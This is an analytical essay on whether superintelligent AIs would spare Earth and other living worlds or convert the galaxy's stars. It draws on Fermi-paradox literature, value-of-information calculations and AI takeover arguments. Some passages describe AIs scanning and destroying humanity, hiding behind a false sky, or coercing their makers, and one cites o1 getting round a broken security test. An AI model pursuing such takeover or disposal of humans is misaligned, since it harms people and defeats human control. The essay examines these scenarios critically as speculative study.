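Vallstrom's diminishing returns would weaken an AI's desire for more stars, but other limits might stop even an AI that still wanted them. Haqq-Misra and Baum base their "sustainability solution" on human history, in which exponential growth has often exhausted the resources it relied on, as it likely did on Easter Island. Other peoples, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly and are no less intelligent. If the same holds elsewhere, civilizations that grow quickly collapse, and the ones that last may grow too slowly to have reached us.

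Exponential growth can't continue for long among the stars. If an economy used all of one star's energy output and then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would need the output of 100 billion stars after about 2,500 years. By then its ships could have travelled at most 2,500 light years, which is not far enough to reach that many stars.

But filling the galaxy doesn't require anything like this rate. Going from one star to 100 billion takes 37 doublings. Spread over ten million years, that is one doubling every 270,000 years, or less than 0.0003 per cent growth a year. A civilization could meet almost any ordinary standard of sustainability and still fill the galaxy many times over in the time available. Limits on growth would explain an unconverted Solar System only if they kept growth even slower than that or stopped it altogether.

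Haqq-Misra and Baum also allow for civilizations that filled the galaxy and then collapsed. Some of them may have left ruins or automatic transmitters that we could still find. A collapse could explain why nobody is here now, but it wouldn't restore a dismantled planet. If AIs had been converting the galaxy, they would have had to collapse before they reached us.

In 1998 the engineer Geoffrey Landis proposed that settlement might spread by percolation, the way water moves through porous rock. In his model, a colony can reach only nearby stars, and some colonies never send out settlers. On a simple grid where each star has six neighbours, the expansion eventually dies out if fewer than about 31 per cent of colonies continue it. Even above that threshold, the expansion can leave empty pockets, and we might live in one. The model is plausible for colonies that decide independently. Copies of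 one probe running the same program would mostly make the same choice, so they would be much less likely to leave gaps by accident.

### Sparse and quiet probes

AIs may also have expanded without doing anything conspicuous. Ivliev thinks an AI with industry in space would have good reasons to send probes to other stars, such as backing up its knowledge, insuring itself against disaster and studying living planets up close. His condition for sending them is pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value the civilization puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes.

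Launching probes could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometre of perfect solar panels near the Earth would collect in nine hours. Launching one a year would take roughly one part in 14 million of humanity's present energy supply, ignoring losses and the energy needed to stop. After 10,000 years, there would be one probe for each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe then built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

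This is a good answer to Popov, because a rational AI could reject an empire and still want backups, but it doesn't show that every expanding AI would stop at backups. Ivliev expects a careful AI to limit copying, since uncontrolled replication would be dangerous, and to avoid disturbing living worlds. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would use the same probes to start building Dyson swarms. So quiet expansion explains our untouched system only if every AI that reached it preferred to expand quietly.

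Ivliev nonetheless calls absence the "cleanest explanation". He thinks old civilizations with this technology probably never arose close enough to reach us, because any other explanation requires unusually sparse expansion, successful concealment or restraint by everyone. He argues that the lack of artefacts in the Solar System counts against even quiet probes.

That evidence is weak for probes as small as his, since even the much larger ones that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe could be here unnoticed. We also couldn't infer from not seeing such a probe whether it had come to store a backup or to study life on Earth.

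## Whether an untouched world is worth more than a copy, a simulation or its raw materials

A probe that could watch the Earth could also start dismantling it, so the AI that sent it would have to compare what it could learn from a living world with what it could gain by using it up. Sunlight is the easiest part of this to price. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light covers a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

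r² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough at Landauer's limit and room temperature for about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second.

### Why a small price may still be too much

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) replied that the Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, and that the same fraction of the $170 billion then owned by Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods company LVMH, is $77. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send $77 to anyone who asks. He would have to want what the money was for. An AI that leaves a hole in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight can reach the Earth has slightly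 less energy for everything else, and gets nothing in return unless it cares about something that lives there.

The hole would also have to be bigger than the calculation suggests, because the Sun isn't a point. For people on Earth to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide. It would let out 14 millionths of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times what the Earth receives, although collectors further out could catch most of the light that would miss the Earth. Waste heat is a worse problem. A swarm that radiated evenly in all directions would send the Earth about as much power in infrared as the planet now gets in sunlight. Since the Earth would still get its sunlight too, it would take in twice as much heat and warm by roughly 50°C. An AI that can dismantle Mercury could surely filter out the infrared before it reached the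 Earth, but it would have to do so deliberately.

Perhaps humans could buy their sunlight from an AI with their labour. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either 10 hot dogs or 15 buns. If each country makes 30 of each for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. However, the example assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still work when cars arrived, but that didn't stop cars from replacing them. Similarly, the gains from trade don't show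 that the Sylvanians' labour is worth more to Freedonia than their land.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is OpenAI's model o1, which in 2024 had to break into a computer as a security test. A fault in the test had stopped the target from starting, so o1 found another fault, started the target itself and had it print out the answer. This shows persistence at a set task, but not that an AI would have unlimited use for energy. His argument about mixed goals seems stronger. As with diminishing returns, an AI with many goals will keep expanding if just one of them always benefits from more energy.

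A mixture like that might also include some slight concern for people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligences might care a little about what happens to humans, partly in the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. One contributor there estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion. On this view, leaving people alone would take almost none of the AI's resources, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI cares about them at all.

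Some of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. This is 0.06 per cent of his fortune and more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's comparison, but Arnault chose the causes himself. One reply to Yudkowsky suggests a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and the founder asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Another reply imagines the AI answering that it has had many predecessors since humans, each with a claim at least as good as theirs, and that humans made no effort to save the Neanderthals. The imagined AI also says that simulations would do just as well for research.

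In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) directly addresses an AI to persuade it to spare humanity. Allowing ten tonnes of space station per person, he calculates that everyone could live in stations weighing about 100 billion tonnes in total, one 60-billionth of the Earth's mass. Sparing the whole planet would mean giving up far more material, since the Earth contains half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that only wanted to keep humans alive might therefore move them into stations and use the Earth for raw materials.

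An AI that wanted energy would have less use for the Earth's rock, because half of Mercury is enough to build a Dyson swarm. Taking the Earth apart against its own gravity would also require about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which is a week of the Sun's entire output and seven times as much energy per kilogram as Mercury would require.

An AI could lose more by waiting than by giving up either sunlight or rock. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans only as uploads, meaning simulated copies of their brains, would take perhaps a trillionth of an AI's resources. But it warns that an impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay in its expansion. If the AI values things 1 per cent less for each year of delay, a month's delay loses it about 0.08 per cent of everything, nearly two million times what it would lose by giving up the Earth's sunlight. A patient AI that expects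 to last a billion years would lose only one part in 12 billion.

The AI needs a reason to leave a star system alone, however little it would give up by doing so. Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. Similarly, the information argument works only if the AI values what it could learn from an untouched world more than the world's raw materials, and couldn't learn the same things with fewer resources, such as from a copy or a simulation.

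### What one fact could be worth

Suppose an AI has to choose between two designs for the computers in its swarms. Design A yields 100 units of whatever the AI wants. Design B yields either 120 or 60, with equal probability, so its expected yield is 90 and the AI chooses A. If the AI could learn B's yield in advance, it would choose B when B yields 120 and A otherwise, for an expected yield of 110 (half of 120 plus half of 100). Knowing B's yield is therefore worth 10 units to the AI, a tenth of what it would get without knowing.

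Decision theorists call this the value of perfect information. If a is the agent's action, s is the unknown state of the world and V(a, s) is the result, it equals

E[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)],

where E means the expected value. In the left-hand term, the agent learns s and then picks the best action. In the right-hand term, it has to pick the action that does best on average.

If the Earth held such a fact with probability q, an AI with one star would find it worthwhile to spare the Earth's sunlight when 0.1q is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or when q is more than about one in 220 million. An AI with a hundred billion stars like the Sun could use the better design at all of them while giving up no more sunlight, so q would need to be only one in 2 × 10¹⁹. For that AI, even leaving the entire Sun alone would be worthwhile if q were one in ten billion.

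This is the best reason for the AI with V = kR to leave a star alone. It would lose only that star's output, but a new fact can improve the output of every other star, so each new fact becomes more valuable as the AI acquires more stars.

If a chance of one in 2 × 10¹⁹ is enough to justify sparing the Earth, it also justifies sparing any asteroid, in case it contains a strange crystal. Turchin recommends that the AI preserve all information because it can't know which will turn out to be critical, but an AI that took this literally could never use anything. He admits that most of his arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. The case for sparing the Earth depends on how much more likely the AI is to learn a critical fact that way than by some other means, including using the Earth's light to think about the problem.

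The value also depends on what the AI already believes. In the example, it changes with how likely the AI thinks B is to be the better design.

| Chance that B yields 120 | Best expected yield without knowing | Expected yield with knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 50% | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| 67% | 100 | 113 | 13 |
| 90% | 114 | 118 | 4 |
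| 100% | 120 | 120 | 0 |

Further evidence about B is worth nothing once the AI is sure either way, and weak evidence can be worth nothing even while the AI is unsure. At even odds, a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 4 units, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable clue would raise B's expected yield only to 96 and the AI would still choose A.

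In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze collected a heat-loving bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone. Two decades later, one of its enzymes made it practical to copy DNA automatically, and much of modern genetics came to rely on the method. The United States Congress had protected Yellowstone in 1872, mainly for its scenery, long before anyone knew what DNA did. But geneticists no longer need the spring, because ordinary laboratory bacteria with the right gene can make as much of the enzyme as anyone wants.

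A billion-year-old superintelligence may have settled nearly every engineering choice it will ever face. The living worlds still worth studying would then be those that could help it with its remaining decisions, such as how to deal with rivals it hasn't met.

### Keeping a copy

The gene for the Yellowstone enzyme is about 2,500 letters long, or 5,000 bits. If most of what an AI wants from a living world is information this compact, it could record the world and then use it for raw materials.

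*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) multiplies the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the group's typical genome size. The total is 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs, give or take 3.6 × 10³⁷, weighing about 50 billion tonnes. Each base pair is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes about 10³⁸ bits. The paper calculates that storing this much data would take 10²¹ of the most powerful supercomputers of the time.

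This is not much information for a superintelligence. DNA is itself a storage medium, and 50 billion tonnes of it would fill a cube about three kilometres wide. By Landauer's principle, overwriting that much memory at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about two seconds.

A useful archive could be much smaller, because most of those cells carry nearly identical DNA. Landenmark and colleagues count every copy because each organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way and because most species need a minimum population to survive, but they note that someone who wanted only to recreate the genes could count each unique one once. One genome from each of ten million species, at five billion base pairs each, would weigh 50 micrograms. A trillion microbial species, which is a high estimate, would add about three milligrams.

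Brains contain information that genes don't. At 100 terabytes per brain, the connections in eight billion human brains would take up 8 × 10²³ bytes, which would weigh about three kilograms if stored at the density of DNA. Turchin guesses that a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold all the information about humans.

Scanning a brain is much harder than storing the scan. To map a brain's connections in full detail, neuroscientists currently have to cut it into thin slices, which destroys it. That would not deter an AI that is about to dismantle the planet. Turchin asks that an AI determined to kill humanity at least scan or freeze people's brains first, so that it can bring them back if it later finds a use for them. An AI persuaded by that argument would not need to leave the Earth intact.

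The original may be worth keeping because a scan could leave out something that later turns out to matter. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe weighed peregrine eggshells from old collections and found that the birds had begun laying eggs with much lighter shells in the late 1940s, soon after the pesticide DDT came into use. The collectors had kept the eggs because they liked them, and if they had kept only photographs, Ratcliffe could not have made his discovery. A superintelligence would make far better records than a photograph, but it would still have to decide what was worth recording in the soil, the oceans and the rocks. Once it had recorded every gene and every brain, though, the chance that it had missed something important might be very small.

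A scan of a world doesn't include what will happen there later. A perfect record of the Earth 100 million years ago would have included dinosaurs and small mammals, but not music or mathematics. An AI that wanted those would have had to wait for them or work out what the mammals' descendants would do.

### Running it forward

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects a curious AI to simulate humans rather than preserve them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a response to Musk's idea of a maximally curious AI, he predicts that it would scan all humans, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans for many rough simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. It would then simulate a trillion other minds, lose interest in those too, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He doubts that leaving a society intact is an efficient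 way to study it. A model as crude as the computer game SimCity, in which each citizen is little more than a set of preferences about traffic, might be enough for many questions.

Defenders of living worlds can reply that some processes have no shortcuts. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without calculating what happens on every day in between. But the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many other processes, including some very simple ones, are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to carry out every step.

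His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. A cell will be black at the next step if exactly one of two conditions holds now: its left-hand neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour is black. If the row starts with a single black cell, that cell's first eight colours are black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white. Nobody has found a quick way to work out its colour at the billionth step, or proved that no quick way exists.

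A simulation of a computationally irreducible process can't skip steps, but it can still run them quickly. A computer runs Rule 30 much faster than a person working on graph paper. With enough hardware, an AI could in principle run a biosphere faster than the real one and see its future first. The harder problem is how much computing this would take.

Simulating every molecule of life on Earth in real time could take the power of half a billion Suns. Landenmark and colleagues put the mass of living things at two trillion tonnes, which is about 7 × 10⁴⁰ molecules if nearly all of it is water. Chemists who simulate molecules usually advance them by about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, at each step. An ideal computer at room temperature would need that much power if it erased one bit per molecule at each step. Reversible computing could reduce this greatly, but the Earth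 sustains its life on only half a billionth of the Sun's power.

Simulating people's minds without simulating their molecules would take far less power. Estimates of how much computation a brain does vary widely. If 10¹⁶ operations a second is enough, with one erasure per operation, an ideal computer could run eight billion minds on about 230 kilowatts. Yudkowsky puts the power needed to keep the actual bodies alive at 800 gigawatts, more than three million times as much. Whether a simulation would use less power than the living people therefore depends on how much detail an AI can leave out without changing the result.

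For some questions, a simulation can leave out almost nothing. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer model of the weather using a printed value, 0.506, instead of the full value, 0.506127. The simulated weather soon bore no resemblance to the original run. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 40 days. Some mutations also depend on single quantum events, such as the decay of one atom, which no scan could predict on the usual understanding of physics. A simulated Earth that began as a near-perfect copy would therefore soon have different weather, and before long different children would be born there.

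The simulation would give the AI a possible future for the Earth, but almost certainly not the real one. For many purposes, that is an advantage. An AI that wanted to know how often industrial societies destroy themselves would learn more from simulating a thousand Earths than from watching the real one, which will have only one outcome.

But all thousand would share the simulator's mistakes. Suppose half of all real industrial societies survive, but an error in the simulator's rules makes 60 per cent of simulated ones survive. Even after a million runs, the AI's estimate would still be close to 60 per cent. A sample of 100 real societies would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by half a point. The AI would therefore have good reason to check its simulations against real worlds, though each additional world would improve the check by less. This is a reason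 to leave a sample of living worlds alone, but probably not all of them.

Real worlds can also contain things that the AI would never think of putting into a simulation. If its model of biology didn't allow for enzymes that work in boiling water, none of its simulated hot springs would produce one. A superintelligence should know enough chemistry to make such surprises rare. It is less clear how well it would understand societies before it had observed many of them.

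### Interfering

Alexander remarks that curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also treat humans as some scientists treated rats. Those scientists built happy colonies for the rats, learned what they wanted to know, and then went back to timing how long rats would swim before they drowned.

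A curious AI could also have a good scientific reason to interfere. Suppose an AI notices that worlds with large moons tend to produce civilizations. The moon might be the cause, or the way such planets form might lead to both the moon and the civilization. Moving a few moons would show which explanation is right, while watching more worlds may not.

Interference can also ruin the evidence. Jane Goodall, Lane's example of a patient observer, set up a feeding station in the early 1960s to attract chimpanzees with bananas, which made them more aggressive around the station. When her team later saw chimpanzees kill members of a neighbouring group, critics suggested that the feeding had caused the violence. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compared records from 18 chimpanzee communities and found that killing was no more common where humans had interfered more. That comparison required communities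 that people had barely disturbed, so even researchers who interfere with some groups need to leave others alone.

How many worlds would an experimenting AI leave alone? If it wants to measure the effect of one intervention, it gets the most precise answer by interfering with half of its worlds and leaving the other half untouched. If it compares k different interventions with the same untouched group, that group should be √k times as large as each of the others. The untouched share of all worlds is then

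√k / (k + √k) = 1 / (√k + 1).

The share of worlds left alone is a quarter with nine interventions and 9 per cent with a hundred. An AI that wanted to test many interventions would therefore experiment on most of its living worlds, and the Earth would have to be one of the few it left alone.

An AI is more likely to leave an untouched world alone because it can start an experiment there at any time, but it can't make the inhabitants forget that they have met aliens. A patient AI should watch first and interfere later, which could keep a young world undisturbed for a very long time. It could also experiment on simulations or rebuilt copies of the planet and keep the original as the control. Good copies would give the AI less reason to disturb the Earth, but also less reason to keep it.

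### Which goals give an AI a reason to spare the original

An AI that wants digits of pi or paperclips needs only those facts about a living world that would change how it builds things. It should study the world before converting it into raw materials, and wait while important choices are still open. Once it has a good scan and has settled its designs, it has no further reason to keep the original. The information argument therefore gives such an AI a reason to delay, perhaps for a long time, but not to leave the world alone permanently.

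An AI that wanted to learn general laws of life or society could also do so mostly through simulation. It would keep some real worlds to check its models and would experiment on others. It would value the Earth as one example among many, so another planet could usually take its place.

Fear of rivals gives an AI a more lasting reason to leave a world untouched. As long as the AI might meet a civilization it hasn't yet seen, evidence about how real civilizations behave could change its decisions. No simulation fully replaces that evidence, because the AI can't be sure it has thought of everything a rival might do. But this fear protects a civilization only while it is weak, for the reason Lane gives. Microbes are safer, if the AI thinks it can learn anything about rivals from them.

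But an AI that wants to know what actually happens on each living world, as an end in itself, can find out only by leaving those worlds alone and watching them. A scan records only the present, a simulation can't reliably predict what will happen, and an experiment would show the results of the AI's interference instead. The AI would never finish, because each year adds new facts. It would still have to weigh those facts against other uses for a star.

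But someone would have to give the AI this goal, and a small mistake could reverse its effect. Alexander argues that rewarding an AI for acting curious doesn't determine what it becomes curious about. He imagines one that explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune and passes every test in training, but has learned to want to know the position of every atom in the Solar System. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy everything in the Solar System, because it could fully know only an empty one.

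## How much of the galaxy would be spared, and how many AIs would have to agree

Most star systems may have no life. An AI that spared living worlds for what it could learn from them could still convert everything else, so if information were its only reason for sparing anything, it might leave only a tiny part of the galaxy alone.

### Reserves

If the AI left alone every star within 100 light years of a living world, it would spare roughly 9,600 stars around that world, assuming stars there are as densely packed as they are near the Sun. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (2022) gives the local density as 0.0799 stars per cubic parsec, where a parsec is 3.26 light years, and a sphere with a radius of 100 light years has a volume of about 121,000 cubic parsecs. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and Fouqué, 2021) lists 339 systems within 10 parsecs, which scales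 up to a similar figure.

If the Milky Way has 100 billion stars, one reserve takes up about one part in ten million of it. The Gaia space telescope observes more than a billion stars, which are about 1 per cent of the galaxy's total according to *Stellar Inventory of the Solar Neighborhood using Gaia DR1* (2017).

The share of the galaxy spared depends on how many living worlds there are. If D living worlds are scattered at random and stars are as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, their reserves cover a share of 1 − e^(−9,600D/10¹¹), allowing for overlap.

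| Living worlds in the galaxy | Share spared if each keeps only its own system | Share spared if each keeps 100 light years around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 9% |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 62% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would prefer the middle column. That might be enough for a world of microbes, since microbes need little from outside their own system.

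Large reserves would also be hard to maintain, because stars drift past each other at tens of kilometres a second. At 30 kilometres a second, a star covers 100 light years in about a million years. A reserve set up when life on Earth began would have had its stars replaced many hundreds of times. The AI would have to keep removing its machinery from stars about to drift in, or predict their paths and never touch them.

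### What the inhabitants would see

An AI that wanted independent histories would have to spare much more than this, because people can see stars more than 100 light years away. The naked eye can see a star like the Sun only out to about 60 light years, so most of the stars in the night sky are brighter ones much further away. The Pole Star is more than 400 light years away. If an AI had enclosed every star outside the reserve, northern sailors could not have steered by the Pole Star, and Galileo could not have observed the Milky Way through his telescope.

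The distant sky affects animals too. In 2013 Marie Dacke and colleagues reported that an African dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line. An AI could perhaps enclose stars while a world had only microbes, then uncover the stars early enough for their light to arrive before anything on that world evolved eyes. For Earth, it would have had to uncover them more than 500 million years ago.

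In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), the zoo hypothesis and Fogg's interdict hypothesis hold that advanced civilizations would follow a uniform policy of avoiding any contact, which includes leaving no visible signs of themselves. A galaxy-wide civilization could hardly follow that policy while enclosing billions of stars.

How much would an AI have to care about independence to give up nearly a whole galaxy for it? The formula that made Musk's comparison more precise, in which an AI with R stars and D living worlds to study gets a value of ln R + ln D, gives a rough answer. Suppose the AI either keeps 100,000 inconspicuous stars for itself or takes all 100 billion apart from the living systems. In the second case the inhabitants can see what it has done, and each world keeps only a share s of its value to the AI. Restraint is better if

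ln 10⁵ + ln D > ln 10¹¹ + ln(sD),

which means that s must be less than one in a million. But a world whose people could see converted stars would still have its own genes, languages and music, and these must be worth more than a millionth of what it had to offer. On these terms the AI converts the galaxy. To leave the sky alone, it would have to put independent histories above nearly everything else, or treat them as something it may not trade at all.

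### Faking the view

The AI could avoid the choice by converting the stars and showing the inhabitants a false sky. *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that we may live in an artificial universe, perhaps a kind of virtual-reality planetarium, designed to make the real one look empty. Baxter used quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy that such simulations would need, and concluded that a Type III civilization could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilization. But no conceivable generator could perfectly simulate a single human culture spread across about 100 light years, so people could in principle disprove the hypothesis by settling enough stars.

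If the Earth itself is real, the AI needs something more like a screen. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Why just simulation?*, Hanson (2001) pointed out that a universe full of posthumans dismantling stars would have to be hidden behind a big "screen" around the Earth or the Solar System. He thought this seemed even harder to do well than simulating everything.

Reproducing the starlight would be easier than hiding the screen's heat. A screen 1,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would need about 0.4 per cent of the Sun's output to reproduce the starlight that normally arrives. But if the screen absorbed sunlight and radiated it away as heat, astronomers would measure its temperature of about 12 K where they now find the 2.7 K background radiation. To avoid this, the AI would have to let the sunlight out or keep the screen cold.

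The distances to stars are harder to fake. As the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars appear to shift slightly against distant ones. Stars painted on that screen would all shift by the same amount, about 270 times as much as the nearest real star does. Every point on the screen would therefore have to send different light in different directions. In 2020 the New Horizons spacecraft photographed two nearby stars from 47 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and they appeared in the expected places, so the illusion would have to work from there too. The AI would also have to let comets through from beyond the screen, or make them.

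Some signals don't involve light. In 1987 detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union caught about two dozen neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, a few hours before telescopes saw the exploding star that had emitted them. A superintelligence might manage all of this, particularly if it only had to produce the right readings on the instruments people actually had. That would be far too much effort for the sake of taking over one planet, but an AI that stood to gain a galaxy might still do it.

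A false sky would also make the AI part of the history it was trying not to influence. In 1572 Tycho Brahe saw a bright new star, and his measurements helped to convince astronomers that the heavens could change. If Earth had been behind a screen, an AI would have decided whether he saw it. The AI could keep its influence small by calculating what the real stars would have done and showing only that, but astronomers behind the screen would mistake any errors for facts about the stars.

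Reserves surrounded by converted stars don't fit what we see, because ordinary stars shine in every direction, far beyond 100 light years. But the conversion may be recent. If an AI had enclosed every star more than 5,000 light years away 5,000 years ago, we would only now begin to see the change. If it isn't recent, the sky fits an AI that has left nearly every star alone, either because it values independent histories or because it never wanted many stars. A perfectly faked sky also fits, but a fake could look like any sky, so what we see is no reason to believe in one.

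### Fifty AIs

Near-total restraint makes the uniformity objection stronger, because a single AI that converts what it can reach would undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose 50 superintelligences have arisen in the galaxy and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. For an even chance that all 50 hold back, each would have to be 98.6 per cent likely to do so, and with a thousand AIs this rises to 99.93 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues raise the same objection to explanations in which civilizations destroy themselves, since even a 99 per cent failure rate would do little to resolve the paradox.

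*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) describes a problem for the zoo hypothesis. It reluctantly concludes that either technological civilizations have been very rare or they are deliberately hiding from us. But it adds that hiding also seems incompatible with their being common, because many civilizations would have no apparent reason to keep the same rules. Wright and colleagues call the assumption that they would the monocultural fallacy.

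The figure of 0.5 per cent assumes that the AIs decide independently. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the case for restraint is good enough to persuade every superintelligence, and that otherwise each accepts it with a probability of 80 per cent. Any one AI still has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, but the chance that all 50 do rises to 50 per cent.

So the objection is strong if the AIs differ for unrelated reasons, but weak if they are all likely to be right or wrong together. If Gallow is right to doubt instrumental convergence, and rationality alone doesn't settle what an AI wants, there is less reason to expect 50 AIs to agree. Defenders of restraint therefore usually look for something that would connect the AIs, such as a common teacher, common motives or a common police force.

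### The first to arrive

Thomas Hair proposed that the first civilization could teach the rest. If the dates when civilizations appear follow a bell curve, the first may be alone in the galaxy for up to 300 million years, which seems long enough to establish a rule.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that Hair had considered time but not distance. Forgan took each civilization and the next to appear, and calculated

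H = c²t² − d²,

where t is the time between their appearances, d is the distance between them and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the earlier one arrives before the later one is able to receive it, so the later one grows up under its influence. If H is negative, the later one develops its own customs first. Two civilizations that appear 20,000 years and 30,000 light years apart, for example, have a negative H.

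He first placed between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random in a ring 7,000 to 9,000 parsecs from the galaxy's centre, and ran each of five versions 10,000 times. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of culture broke repeatedly. He then used 30 simulated galaxies with more realistic stars and planets. Every one had at least one broken link, even when complex life was rare and the gaps between civilizations were as long as 300 million years. When life was common, H was nearly always negative.

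In a second study, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan counted how many separate groups civilizations would form. The first civilization leads a group, and every later one that it can reach in time joins. The first one it can't reach starts another group, and the process repeats. When civilizations typically lasted 100,000 years, the fewest groups he found was about three, and this required a thousand or more civilizations to appear within a few million years of each other. When they appeared over hundreds of millions of years, nearly every civilization was its own group until there were more than 300 civilizations. He concludes that a single club is possible only if all civilizations last much longer than a million years and appear fairly close together in time. Usually, separate groups form, and if one bans contact with young worlds, another may disagree.

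These results depend heavily on civilizations dying. Closely spaced arrivals help in the second study because a civilization that lasts 100,000 years never overlaps with one that appears a million years later. A superintelligence with backups around many stars might not die. The widest distance in that model is about 65,000 light years, so by Forgan's test, a first AI that survived would reach every civilization that appeared more than 65,000 years after it. It would need 6.5 million years with probes travelling at a hundredth of light speed, which is a small part of the head start that Hair expects.

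Forgan allows for this in the earlier paper, where he says one very long-lived civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke. He considers such a civilization improbable, and in the later paper he says even an ancient, long-lived one fails to unite the galaxy. That may be right for biological species, but very long-lived civilizations could easily be the norm among AIs that copy themselves and don't age.

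Even a young civilization that is reached in time may hear the rule, understand it and still build an AI that breaks it. Forgan also points out that a clique's customs can change as it gains members, so that it drops a treaty it once respected. He thinks that if the whole galaxy follows one rule, somebody has most likely imposed it, by politics or by force.

### Successors, mergers and force

Lane thinks the objection does not apply to his own hypothesis. He argues that only one advanced civilization would be active in a region at a time, and that any civilization that replaced it would, by hypothesis, have the same motives.

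But a successor that wanted paperclips could be just as curious and as keen to survive, and still have a use for the metal. Lane's claim also applies to each region separately. If each region had its own ruler and one in ten of them converted stars, we would see the results, however carefully our own ruler behaved.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, proposes that AIs that meet would absorb each other's intelligence and merge. A network of merged AIs would have no rogue members, which removes what he considers the main weakness of the zoo hypothesis. He thinks such a network would mostly ignore us. It might also deliberately leave us alone until we had built an AI of our own, in case that AI's algorithms were different enough to be worth having.

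A merger would produce one policy, but that policy might not be restraint. If one AI wanted to study living worlds and the other wanted as many computers as possible, the merged AI might want some of both and keep expanding. De Visscher expects the network to stay inconspicuous because detectable signs of intelligence would waste resources. His argument is reasonable for radio leakage, but the waste heat of an AI that used a lot of energy would be conspicuous.

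*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 forum post, gives the harshest reply. It argues that either humanity is first or something reliably stops civilizations like ours from leaving a large mark on the galaxy. Its author suspects that AI stops them, because large-scale industry in space needs enormous computing power, and anyone with that much will build a human-level AI before filling the galaxy. The AI could kill its makers, persuade them or coerce them. Persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AI that killed its makers would also have to choose to stay small itself. The author thinks coercion is the likeliest of the three, because an AI might suppress expansion for many reasons, such as believing that expansion is dangerous or immoral.

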